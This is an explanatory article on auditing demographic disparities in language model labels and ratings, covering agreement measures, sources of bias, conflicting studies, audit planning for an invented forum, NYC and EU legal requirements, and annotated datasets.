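# Is the Bias in the Data or in the Model? Auditing Demographic Disparities in Language Model Outputs

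## Where a demographic disparity in model output can come from

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn patterns from a very large body of text and use them to reply to instructions. Organisations also use them to sort and judge. A website may use one to detect toxic comments, a social scientist to rate thousands of emails for politeness, and an employer or hospital to rank applicants or patients. Researchers who audit these outputs often find that they differ by demographic group. A model's ratings of how offensive jokes are may match White readers' ratings more closely than Black readers', or the same CV may get a different score under a different name. A flaw in the model is one of several possible causes, and fixing one cause usually does nothing about the others.

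Much of the research on causes concerns labels on contested text, so the basic terms come from there.

### Labels, prompts and agreement

A label is the category or score assigned to a text, such as "toxic" or "not toxic", or a number from 1 to 5. An annotator is a person who assigns labels. Many researchers now have a language model label the texts instead, because it costs less and spares people from reading abuse all day. The prompt is the instruction the model receives with each text. One prompt used in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) begins "Carefully review the text below and assess whether it is toxic" and goes on to ask for a yes or a no. The model's answer is its label.

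Toxicity has no answer key, so the auditor compares the model with people. Agreement is the share of cases in which the model gives the same label as a given annotator, and a group's agreement pools the cases of all its members. Suppose a model and four annotators, two from group A and two from group B, label four comments:

| Comment | Model | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A slur | toxic | toxic | toxic | toxic | toxic |
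| 2. A sarcastic joke | toxic | toxic | not toxic | not toxic | not toxic |
| 3. Blunt criticism | not toxic | not toxic | not toxic | toxic | not toxic |
| 4. A thank-you note | not toxic | not toxic | not toxic | not toxic | not toxic |

The model matches group A in 7 of 8 cases (87.5%) and group B in 5 of 8 (62.5%), a demographic gap of 25 percentage points. If the model changes its label for the joke, it matches each group in 7 of 8 cases and the gap disappears. If the model stays the same but the joke is replaced with a second thank-you note that everyone, including the model, labels "not toxic", the model matches group A in 8 of 8 cases and group B in 7 of 8, which halves the gap. An auditor can therefore shrink the gap by changing either the model or the test, and cannot tell from the size of the gap alone which of the two is responsible.

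Many studies use ratings instead of yes-or-no labels, and these often measure closeness by distance or correlation instead. Distance is the number of points between the model's rating and a person's rating or a group's average. Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the model's ratings rise and fall with the group's. If a group rates four texts 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the model rates them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the model never gives the same rating as the group and is always one point away, but the correlation is 1. Two studies of the same model can therefore rank the same groups differently because they chose different measures.

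### Two things called "the data"

People who say that the bias is "in the data" may mean the training data or the evaluation dataset. A model learns from training data in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of text. In fine-tuning, a later and shorter stage, developers adjust it with example answers and human feedback. The evaluation dataset is the texts and human labels that an auditor uses to test the finished model.

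The literature uses "data" to mean both training data and evaluation datasets. Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024), in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, suggest that the training data may under-represent the groups with whom their models agree least. Brown and colleagues instead attribute the gaps they find to the evaluation dataset, with its particular annotators and texts. A gap that comes from the training data can appear wherever the model is used. One that comes from the evaluation dataset may vanish when the auditor picks another test, though it can also indicate a real problem with similar texts and people.

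### Six places where a gap can start

| Where the gap starts | How it arises | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The model absorbs associations and one-sided viewpoints from its text | The text collection, followed by a new pretraining run, which only the developer can do |
| Fine-tuning | The feedback rewards answers that some groups prefer | The feedback or the people who give it, followed by new fine-tuning |
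| Test texts | The evaluation dataset holds many texts on which the groups differ | The selection of texts, so that it resembles the texts in real use |
| Annotator pool | The annotators from a group are few, or unlike the rest of that group | Recruitment |
| Prompt | The model's instructions define the concept differently from the annotators' | The wording |
| Decision format | A scale, a cutoff or a rule for unusable answers turns similar judgements into different labels | The scale, the cutoff or the rule |

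The evidence is most direct for pretraining as a source of disparity. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 780 snapshots of models taken during training. It used pairs of sentences that differ in a word or so, such as one describing Italy as full of lazy people and one describing it as full of diligent people, and recorded which the model found more probable. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, an open model with published snapshots, the preference for stereotyped versions formed in about the first 7% of pretraining and then stayed mostly stable, including through fine-tuning. The preference was also stronger where the stereotyped words occurred together more often in the pretraining text.

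Cleaning the pretraining text doesn't reliably reduce bias, though. When Yahia and colleagues compared models that differed only in their pretraining text, leaving out Reddit brought the gender scores closer to neutral on two benchmarks but moved the race scores in opposite directions. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) supports the emphasis on pretraining. After the researchers exchanged fine-tuning data between model families, the models' biases still resembled those of models with the same pretraining. Those were cognitive biases, the systematic errors of reasoning that psychologists study in people. Neither experiment measured agreement with annotators, so it is plausible but unproven that a preference for stereotyped sentences leads to a gap in toxicity labels.

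Fine-tuning can add its own slant. Developers commonly build a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new answers in their place. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) put opinion-survey questions to seven open reward models and ranked 60 demographic groups by how closely each model's preferences matched theirs. The models ranked the groups similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, and came closest to people from the American South with less formal education. Agreement between models was strong for income (0.91) but weak for ethnicity (0.3), so the results are weaker evidence about racial gaps than the overall figure suggests. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that the direction of stereotype bias differs between reward models. Leading models also leaned against stereotypes on race and religion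 but towards them on gender and profession, and these biases cancelled out in the average.

The other four sources of disparity are in the test. *Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) examined 27 chatbot conversations that GPT-4 rated safe but most annotators rated unsafe. In 17, the user asked for medical or legal advice, for example, and the chatbot gave an innocuous answer. Including more such conversations in the test would lower the model's agreement with people even if the model didn't change. It would also make agreement differ between groups if one group objected to chatbot advice more than another.

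Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) observed in *NLPositionality* that datasets tend to align with the kind of people who labelled them. The annotators of Dynahate, a hate speech dataset, were mostly young, White, British women, and its labels correlated well with those of new volunteers from similar groups.

A flawed prompt can create a disparity without anyone noticing. Brown and colleagues point out that in the study by Santy and colleagues, the human volunteers judged hate speech, while the model's instructions used a broader definition that covered rude, aggressive or unreasonable language. A model that follows the broader definition will flag more texts, and it will tend to match the annotators who also flag more, whatever their background.

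Decision format has a similar, easily missed effect. Movva and colleagues asked models for a safety rating from 1 to 5, but the annotators had answered yes-or-no questions, so the researchers also split the scale in two to match. When the prompt asked GPT-4 only for a rating, its correlation with the average annotator was 0.56 on the full scale and 0.47 after the split. Unusable answers raise a similar problem. In *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (Sun, Pei and colleagues, 2025), the model Tulu2-7B gave no valid rating for 7.5% of the texts in the offensiveness task, and an auditor has to drop those texts or invent a label for them.

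### Four studies that disagreed

Between 2023 and 2024, four teams studied which people language models agree with. For any given task, each team took its human labels from a single dataset, and their findings conflicted.

Santy and colleagues recruited volunteers online from 87 countries. For hate speech, 484 of them judged 300 statements, and GPT-4's labels correlated at 0.39 with those of Asian American annotators and 0.38 with those of White annotators. That 0.01 difference is weak evidence that models agree most with Asian Americans, though later papers cite it as showing this. The correlation for Pacific Islanders and Native Australians was 0.57, but it was based on only 27 annotations. When the task was to judge whether an action is socially acceptable, GPT-4's labels correlated more strongly with those of White annotators (0.70) than with those of Asian annotators (0.63).

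*Aligning with Whom?* (Sun, Pei and colleagues, November 2023) compared ratings from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two models of Google's FLAN family with those in POPQUORN, a dataset in which Americans rated the offensiveness of Reddit comments and the politeness of emails. The study became known in the literature as evidence that models agree best with White people and women. The published 2025 version covers nine models and draws more cautious conclusions. All nine models' politeness ratings were closer to those of White annotators than to those of Black annotators. For offensiveness, this was true of six models, while two showed no significant difference and one was slightly closer to Black annotators. The closer agreement with women appeared almost only in politeness and was small. GPT-4's ratings were 0.065 points closer to women's averages than to men's on a five-point scale.

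Schäfer and colleagues ran GPT-4o and Claude on the same dataset in 2024. They too found the models' ratings closer to those of White annotators than to those of Black annotators, by 0.19 to 0.22 points for offensiveness and about 0.15 for politeness. They found no significant effect of gender, although their estimate for politeness was 0.05 points in women's favour for both models, close to Sun and colleagues' figure for GPT-4. Sun and colleagues compared the model with each group's average rating, while Schäfer and colleagues sampled three individual ratings per text and allowed for each annotator's habits, which probably left them with more noise. The two studies therefore disagree less about the size of the gender effect than about whether it is distinguishable from zero.

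Movva and colleagues compared human safety ratings of chatbot conversations with ratings from five models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B. They used DICES-350, a set of 350 conversations all rated by the same 112 annotators, who came from ten combinations of race and gender. To test whether GPT-4 agreed unusually well or badly with any group, they shuffled the annotators' demographic labels 5,000 times and measured how much the correlations varied by chance. Every group's actual correlation fell within the chance range. But that range was wide, from 0.44 to 0.64 for Latina women, and they conclude that the dataset is too small to show whether GPT-4 agrees with some groups more than others. Individuals within a group also differed from one another about as much as annotators in general did.

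Some of the contradiction disappears because a lead of 0.01 and an undersized sample are weak evidence. The tasks, annotators and measures also differed. These are early results, on models from 2024 or before, and later work tested them on several datasets at once. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) compared five datasets and found that only the gap between White and Black annotators had the same direction in all of them.

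### Two readings

One view is that most gaps are dataset-specific, meaning that their size or direction changes with the evaluation dataset and is similar across models. Brown and colleagues hold this view because, when they ran three models and three prompts on four datasets, the models mostly favoured the same groups within a dataset but not across datasets. If they are right, switching to another model will probably leave a user's gap unchanged, and a published finding about whom a model favours is weak evidence about the user's own texts. The user needs labels on those texts from the people the decisions will affect.

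The other reading is that the gaps depend on the model, even when the data and prompt stay the same. In *AltRA-Test* (2026), for example, four models pass a test of agreement with the DICES-350 annotators as a whole, but only Gemma-3-12B also passes in every demographic group. If this reading is right, choosing a different model can reduce the gaps. The user should run every candidate on the same labelled texts, and run them again whenever the supplier updates the model, because the earlier results apply only to the old version.

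The same results can show both a disparity shared by all models and a difference between models. In the politeness ratings of Sun and colleagues, all nine models are closer to White annotators than to Black annotators, so a user could not avoid the disparity by switching among them. But the gap ranges from 0.07 points for FLAN-UL2 to 0.27 for GPT-3.5, almost four times as much, so a user could reduce it by choosing FLAN-UL2 over GPT-3.5.

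## Defining the use, the groups and the harm before testing

FLAN-UL2's advantage over GPT-3.5 comes from Americans' ratings of how polite emails are. Whether it should influence anyone's choice of model depends on what they want the model to do and who will be affected by the results. An audit therefore starts with a short plan, written before anyone runs a model, that states the task, the people affected, the outcome that would harm them, the groups to compare and the size of gap that would matter. Writing the plan first also keeps the auditor from looking through twenty results and reporting whichever group or measure gives the most striking or reassuring answer.

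### A forum that removes posts

Take an invented city forum that receives 200,000 posts a month. Its owners want a language model to read each post and say whether it is toxic, and their software will delete every post that gets a yes. The plan might look like this:

| Item | The forum's entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Enforce the forum's rule against personal abuse, on short posts in English |
| People affected | Authors, who can lose a post, and readers, who see any abuse that the model misses |
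| Harm | Deletion of a post that obeys the rule |
| Groups | Authors who write in African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, and all other authors |
| Gap that matters | One percentage point in the wrongful deletion rate, the share of a group's rule-abiding posts that the software deletes |

In the first row, the rule bans personal abuse but the prompt asks about toxicity, and a model could reasonably call a post toxic because its author swore about a football result. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) argues that auditors should question a system's target before they measure its errors. Its main example is an algorithm that US health systems used to pick patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted future costs, and health systems had spent less on Black patients than on White patients with comparable illnesses,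 so Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. An auditor who only compared predicted costs with actual costs could have missed this. Predicting something closer to medical need would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Ragnedda and Ruiu point out that whoever picked the target has already made a policy choice, in reply to the objection that auditors should assess systems and leave policy to others. They agree that auditors shouldn't replace legislators or courts, but they want the audit to record who picked the target, what the alternatives were, who controls the system, who bears its errors and who can challenge a decision. The forum's auditor has to write down that the owners are using toxicity as a stand-in for abuse and ask them why, but doesn't have to settle whether swearing is acceptable.

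The choice between authors and readers determines what data the audit needs. The agreement figures in the previous section compare models with readers, and most of those comparisons ignore who wrote the texts, so they can't show whether authors from one group lose more posts. If the forum's main worry were abuse that stays up, the auditor would instead need annotators from the groups that abuse usually targets, and would count the abusive posts that the model let through. A model that flags posts more readily misses less abuse but deletes more innocent posts, so a plan that mentions only one of these harms can lead the owners to make the other worse.

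An auditor has good reason to decide before testing how to express the gap, because the same gap can look large or small depending on the measure. Suppose people who write in African American English contribute 20,000 of the 200,000 posts each month, and 95% of posts in each group obey the rule. If the model wrongly deletes 3% of that group's 19,000 rule-abiding posts and 2% of everyone else's, the group loses 190 more posts a month than it would at the lower rate. The auditor can report this as a gap of one percentage point, as a wrongful deletion rate 50% higher, or as the shares of rule-abiding posts that stay up, 97% and 98%, whose ratio is 0.99. All three are correct, but the last makes the gap seem negligible.

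The threshold also determines how many posts people must check. To have an 80% chance of telling a 3% rate from a 2% rate at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs about 3,800 posts from each group that people have confirmed obey the rule. With 500 posts per group, the auditor would expect 15 wrongful deletions in one group and 10 in the other, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The auditor also can't rely on a random sample of the forum's posts, because only one in ten would come from the smaller group. If the owners can't have that many posts checked, they should know before they start that their audit can only detect larger gaps.

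### Do published results carry over?

The owners might hope to avoid all this by choosing the model that did best on a published bias test. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) checked whether that works for the link between gender and occupation, a well-studied bias. They ran seven models, three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM, through three abstract tests and three realistic writing tasks. They call the abstract tests "trick tests" because researchers design them to draw out a biased answer, not to resemble anything a user would ask for.

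In one abstract test, the model read sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" and had to say whom the pronoun meant. Lum and colleagues measured how much more probability the model gave to the right answer when the pronoun fitted the stereotype. The other two tests, neutrality and skew, used fragments such as "accountant is" and compared the probability of a male next word with that of a female one. Neutrality averages the distance from an even split in either direction. Skew averages the lean towards men, counting a lean towards women as negative. The two can give opposite results. A model that made every nurse a woman and every plumber a man would get the worst possible neutrality score, but its skew would be zero if the list held equal numbers of each kind of job.

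The realistic tasks were to write a persona (a sketch of a fictional user that product designers work from), a short paragraph for English learners, and a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have a given job. For each of 40 occupations and each task, Lum and colleagues generated 30 texts with each Llama model and 64 with each Flan-PaLM model. They then counted the pronouns and applied the same three measures.

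Among the three Llama models, the middle-sized one, with 13 billion parameters, looked least biased on all three abstract tests. The realistic tasks give nine more comparisons, one for each combination of task and measure, and the same model was least biased in two of them, neutrality in the English exercises and skew in the bedtime stories. Choosing a size at random would identify the least biased model in three of the nine on average. The Flan-PaLM results were similar. Results also differed among the realistic tasks, so a model's bias in bedtime stories was a poor guide to its bias in personas.

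This is a small result on old models, covering one stereotype and two genders, and Lum and colleagues wrote the realistic prompts themselves instead of collecting them from users. Newer models could behave more consistently from task to task. Nobody appears to have repeated the exact experiment on them, but several 2026 audits are relevant to the same question.

*VIBE* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models that take speech as input. To study gender, the researchers used recordings of 91 actors speaking the same 12 sentences, so that only the voices differed. Each model responded to the recordings in five tasks: suggesting hobbies to the speaker, writing a short story, profiling a customer in a luxury shop, casting for a film and reviewing a job candidate. The researchers scored the difference between the answers for male and female speakers from 0 to 100. With two groups, the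 score is the percentage of one group's answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match.

| Task | Mean score for gender, 12 models |
|---|---|
| Candidate review | 1.93 |
| Film casting | 6.07 |
| Luxury shop | 10.56 |
| Short story | 12.10 |
| Hobby suggestions | 14.02 |

Accents produced a similar spread, from 2.31 for candidate review to 12.29 for hobbies. The ranking of models also changed with the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the second-highest gender score on hobbies and the seventh-highest on stories, while Microsoft's Phi-4-MM was seventh on hobbies and second on stories. A buyer choosing between the two would therefore prefer Phi-4-MM for hobbies and Gemini for stories. However, DeSTA had one of the three highest scores on every task, and Qwen2.5-Omni-3B one of the two lowest, so a buyer who tested only one task would still have had reason to avoid DeSTA.

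These scores measure difference, not harm. Suggesting yoga to women and hiking to men changes the score a lot but may do little harm. On the candidate review, which included a recommended salary, five of the 12 models still treated male and female voices differently by a statistically significant amount. The plan therefore has to specify which differences matter.

Even within one task, the setting of a question can change the result. In *Contextual StereoSet*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) took questions from an older benchmark and asked models which of three answers "most people would consider typical": a stereotyped one, a counter-stereotyped one or an irrelevant one. They kept the answers fixed and added a premise about the country, the year, the style of conversation and the kind of person present. They tested 13 models in two designs, and six of the models went through the more detailed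 one, with 50 questions in 360 settings each. Setting the scene in 1990 rather than 2030 raised the rate of stereotyped answers in all six, significantly so in four, where the increase was 5 to 9 percentage points. Framing the conversation as gossip raised it significantly in five, by 3 to 7 points. Describing an observer as unlike the person addressed raised it by 13 points in DeepSeek v3.2 and by 0.1 points in Claude Haiku 4.5.

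Some of these effects also depended on the model family. In the larger design, with 4,229 questions, gossip lowered the rate in Llama and Mistral models. Basu and Chakraborty accept that a sceptic could call this a test of knowledge about stereotypes. The objection is reasonable, because a model that gives more stereotyped answers for 1990 may be describing 1990 accurately. The experiment is good evidence that a bias score depends on the setting, but weak evidence about how a model would treat real people. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) similarly reports that outputs shift even when the added context has no logical bearing on the question.

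Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, gave seven recent models seven kinds of task about the same groups. When GPT-5.4-mini had to choose which of two people should get authority or resources, it refused 23% of the prompts and picked the stereotyped option in all the rest. When it completed sentences, it refused almost nothing and gave the stereotyped completion 57% of the time. Kumar and colleagues, who work for the vendor Enkrypt AI, conclude that safety training suppresses stereotypes where a test is obvious and leaves them in place elsewhere. GPT-5.4-mini's results don't fit this explanation very well, because its answers were more stereotyped on the more obvious test. The gap between the two tasks was 43 percentage points for this model, but its cause is still unknown. A plan should also say how to count refusals, because an auditor who left them out would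 report that GPT-5.4-mini made the stereotyped choice 100% of the time, while one who counted them as harmless answers would report 77%.

The most encouraging evidence that results from invented sentences carry over to real text comes from an audit of names, though the names were those of politicians, countries and companies, not members of demographic groups. In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) generated about 1,000 sentences for each of 12 tasks, worded so that the right label doesn't depend on the name. For example, a country whose "funding claims collapsed when partners requested verification" isn't credible, whichever country it is. They then swapped the names and recorded how the predictions changed across 16 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), three languages and four versions of the prompt,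 which produced 1.9 billion data points. They also compared the resulting scores with scores from real news, tweets and fact-checks. For two Llama models, the correlations were between 0.74 and 0.98.

The direction of the bias mostly stayed the same when the model, language or prompt changed. Western countries scored higher than those of the Global South throughout, and the richest countries scored higher than the poorest in every task. But changing the task could reverse the result for a particular name. Israel scored 0.149 standard deviations above the average country across three tasks and 0.427 below it when the task was to detect breaches of international law. Financial companies did well on product quality (0.103) and badly on regulatory violations (−0.139).

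Elbouanani and colleagues didn't test whether demographic groups behave like countries and companies. If they do, the forum's owners could learn more from a different model's results on abuse in posts than from their own model's results on job applications. That would fit Brown and colleagues' view that most gaps are dataset-specific. Either way, no published test covers the forum's own posts and authors.

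### What a general test can still do

A developer that releases a model to millions of people can't know the forum's rules or test every use on its own. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) favour tests tied to a context, but concede in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that each one takes substantial work and that the number of contexts multiplies with every population, use and personal attribute. Fifty uses, 20 populations and ten attributes would require 10,000 audits, even without testing combinations such as older women. Money limits even large projects. Elbouanani and colleagues left out GPT and Gemini because running their audit through paid services would have cost too much.

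A general benchmark avoids most of this work. It uses the same questions for every model, so a buyer can compare suppliers and a developer can compare versions. Google tested PaLM 2 and Anthropic tested early Claude models on the Bias Benchmark for QA, a set of questions about people that give too little information for a fair answer. Anthropic noted an improvement from Claude 1 to Claude 2. That is a fair comparison of the two versions on those questions, but it is not evidence about deleted forum posts.

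Anthis and colleagues argue that a developer couldn't certify a model as fair for every use, even with perfect measurement. They start from the usual mathematical definitions of group fairness. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates across groups, equalised odds requires equal error rates, and calibration requires that a positive prediction be right equally often for each group. All of these are properties of a model on a particular population, and a general-purpose model isn't tied to one. They cite a 2021 proof by Lechner and colleagues that only trivial models, such as one that gives everyone the same answer, can be fair on every population.

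Suppose a moderation model wrongly deletes 1% of rule-abiding posts about everyday matters and 5% of those about politics, whoever writes them. On a forum where two groups each devote 20% of their posts to politics, each group loses 1.8% of its rule-abiding posts. On another forum, where one group devotes 20% of its posts to politics and the other 60%, the rates are 1.8% and 3.4%. The model is the same on both forums, but a certificate of equal error rates from the first would be false on the second.

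Whether a model should use information such as a person's sex also depends on what it is used for. A lender may have to ignore an applicant's sex, whereas a doctor may need to know a patient's sex or that a patient is pregnant. Removing this information from the model to suit the lender would harm the patient. Anthis and colleagues add that combining two fair components doesn't guarantee a fair system. For the forum, the auditor should therefore test the model together with whatever decides appeals.

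This argument counts strongly against a fairness certificate but much less against benchmarks. Anthis and colleagues say that they didn't develop their claims mathematically, that a framework made for general-purpose systems might avoid the limits they describe, and that they haven't measured how far a model could partly satisfy the definitions in practice. A model could have tolerable gaps in nearly all its uses without being provably fair in all of them, and that would be good enough for most buyers if someone could show it. They suggest having AI systems write test cases and judge the answers so that tests can cover many more contexts, although the judging model brings its own biases. They also ask developers to share information about users' real prompts, which would make realistic tests easier to write.

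Given the evidence on transfer, general tests are useful for ruling out a model as bad as DeSTA and for noticing that an update has changed something. They are a poor way to choose among the remaining models, as Lum and colleagues' buyer was trying to do, because that choice needs a test on the intended use.

### Whose data the law counts

Lawmakers who require a bias audit also have to say whose data the auditor should use. The two laws below differ on this, and both matter for audits of decisions about people, but neither covers the forum. One concerns hiring and promotion, and the other's list of high-risk uses leaves out ordinary content moderation.

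New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated tools in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets much of the audit plan in advance. It defines the groups by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, so an employer worried about age or accent has to add those. The measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the sample median instead of the selection rate. An employer that interviews only the top tenth of applicants would therefore publish figures based on a cutoff it doesn't use.

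The rules let an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it has given the auditor its own data, or if it has never used the tool. An employer whose own three years of data are enough for a statistically significant audit may still choose a pooled one. Auditors may use test data, meaning anything other than records from the tool's actual use, only when there are too few real records, and the published summary must explain why test data were used.

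Pooling data helps small employers, whose own numbers may be too low to draw conclusions from. But even in the department's worked example, which uses several employers' data, a single selection can change a small group's impact ratio considerably. The tool selected seven of the 17 Native American women, for an impact ratio of 0.789. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

Pooling can also hide a disparity at one employer. Suppose a large employer selects half of its 500 male applicants and half of its 500 female applicants, while a small one selects 50 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women. The pooled rates are 50% for men and 45% for women, an impact ratio of 0.90. The small employer's ratio is 0.40, but the data rules don't require the auditor to report it separately. If gaps depend on the job and the applicants, as the evidence above suggests they often do, the employer that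 most needs a warning may not get one. The audit may also fail to warn an employer that has never used the tool, which can adopt it based solely on data from other companies' applicants.

The law has been in effect since July 2023, but enforcement has been poor. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called enforcement "ineffective", citing badly handled complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). In August, Cunningham and Witt (2026) still listed these gaps among the main recent developments for employers.

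The EU's AI Act ties the data more closely to the use. Its Article 10 applies to high-risk systems, which include many tools for hiring, education and access to essential services. In the current text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, training, validation and testing data must be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete in view of the system's purpose. Their statistical properties must suit the people on whom the system will be used. The data must also take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will be used, as far as its purpose requires. Here too, providers may pool datasets to meet the standard for representative data, but the combination must fit the intended use.

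Under Recital 122 of the Act, in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 122* text, a provider that trained and tested its system on data reflecting the intended setting should be presumed to have met the corresponding data requirement. Article 10 covers both meanings of "the data" from the previous section, but where a system involves no training, its rules apply only to the testing data.

None of this binds providers of high-risk systems yet. The obligations were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the obligations without changing the requirements on representative data and setting. Stand-alone systems, which include those for employment according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, now have until 2 December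 2027, and systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay is that the European standards bodies twice missed their deadline for the technical standards on how to comply. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* timeline, and were still working on the rest.

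## Choosing labelled data and describing its annotators

An audit of contested text needs data that reflect the intended setting, as the AI Act requires, but it also needs labels from people and a record of who those people are. Datasets with both are scarce. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, cite a review of 63 datasets of offensive language, only 12 of which came with detailed information about the annotators.

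Benchmarks built to test fairness can reveal stereotyping, but they rarely show whose judgement of a text a model shares. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) screened 137 candidates and kept 16. All 16 are sentence pairs or prompts like those described above, so they can't show this.

### What the data must contain

To measure agreement by group, the auditor needs each annotator's own label for each text, the annotator's background, and an anonymous code that links all the labels from one person. Each text also needs labels from several people. If only group A labelled the abusive posts and only group B the harmless ones, a gap in agreement could be due entirely to differences between the posts.

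The annotators should also have answered the same question the model will answer in use. For the forum, that means labelling personal abuse, not rudeness or hate speech. Because the forum's plan compares authors, its auditor would also need posts whose authors' dialect is known or can at least be estimated. Most of the datasets below don't offer this.

| Dataset | Texts | Annotators | Labels per text | What they judged |
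|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLPositionality (hate speech) | 299 statements | 1,082 online volunteers | about 17 at publication | Whether a text is hate speech |
| POPQUORN offensiveness | 1,500 Reddit comments | 262 Americans, quota sample | 8.7 | How offensive a comment is, from 1 to 5 |
| POPQUORN politeness | 3,718 emails | 506 Americans, quota sample | 6.7 | How polite an email from a colleague is, from 1 to 5 |
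| Wikipedia toxicity | 159,463 comments | roughly 3,000 crowd workers | about 10 | Whether a comment is toxic |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 39,565 social media posts | 8,472 crowd workers | 3.4 | Whether a post contains hate |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | about 45,000 posts | 263 crowd workers | 3 | Whether a post could offend anyone |
| Annotators with Attitudes (larger study) | 571 tweets and other posts | 173 crowd workers, chosen by race and politics | 6 | How offensive and how racist a post is |
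| DICES-350 | 350 chatbot conversations | 123 Americans, chosen by race and age | 123 | Safety, through 16 questions |

The counts for NLPositionality and Wikipedia come from Brown and colleagues, who report 2,893 Wikipedia annotators in their text and 3,356 in their summary table. The counts for Measuring Hate Speech come from *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2025). The teams that built the other datasets published the remaining figures, in papers including *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) and *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023).

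The table leaves out much about how each team found its people and texts. Santy and colleagues recruited for NLPositionality through LabintheWild, a website where people take part in experiments to learn about themselves. In this case, they learned how their judgements compared with those of an AI system and of similar people. Participants were unpaid and could be minors, and about three-quarters of the hate speech labels collected by the time of publication came from people aged 30 or under.

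Pei and Jurgens paid their POPQUORN annotators $12 an hour through Prolific, a recruitment company, which matched the sample to the US population on sex, age and race. (Brown and colleagues name a different company, Lucid, which is one reason to read a dataset's original paper.) Pei and Jurgens deliberately picked many borderline comments because they expected annotators' backgrounds to matter most there. Of the 3,718 emails in the politeness set, 2,346 are versions that earlier participants had rewritten to sound more polite, so an audit on this set mostly covers edited email.

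For Wikipedia, the published account covers a sister dataset on personal attacks. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016), in *Ex Machina*, tried several wordings of their question and kept the one that annotators agreed on most. They also dropped anyone who scored below 70% on test comments with known answers. Both steps reduce careless errors, but they can also reduce honest disagreement, which an auditor of demographic gaps wants to study. The test excluded only about 2% of contributors, so its effect was probably small. Their choice of comments had a larger effect. Attacks made up 0.9% of randomly chosen comments, against 16.9% of those written by blocked users around the time of a block, and most of the dataset comes from the blocked users.

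A dataset's size can also mislead. Measuring Hate Speech has 135,556 labels, but many posts have only one or two, and the average annotator labelled about 16 posts. When *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) kept only posts with at least two labels and annotators with at least 20, fewer than one in six posts remained (6,227). Every annotator rated all of DICES-350, but it has few texts, and they come from people trying to provoke a chatbot. According to *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), most DICES conversations don't split annotators into opposing groups, while the Annotators with Attitudes posts often do.

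For audits in other languages or on other subjects, the survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) lists further datasets that keep annotators' labels separate, including one on misogyny in Arabic.

### How recruitment and wording can change the favoured group

An audit can find that the same model ratings favour Black annotators in one dataset and White annotators in another, because the datasets may recruit different people within each group. "Black annotators" may be mostly students in one dataset and span all ages in the other. In POPQUORN, people aged 60 to 64 rated the same comment about 0.49 points more offensive than people aged 25 to 29 did, after adjusting for race, gender and education. The difference between Black and White annotators was 0.29. Recruiting older or younger people for one group could therefore move its average from one side of the model's rating to the other.

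The number of recruits also matters if the auditor correlates a model's scores with each group's average rating. POPQUORN took its comments from an older dataset, Ruddit, whose annotators had picked the most and least offensive comments from small sets. Pei and Jurgens found that Ruddit's scores had a correlation of 0.66 with the average ratings of White annotators in POPQUORN, but only about 0.4 with those of Black and Asian annotators. They suggest that Ruddit's annotators were mostly White.

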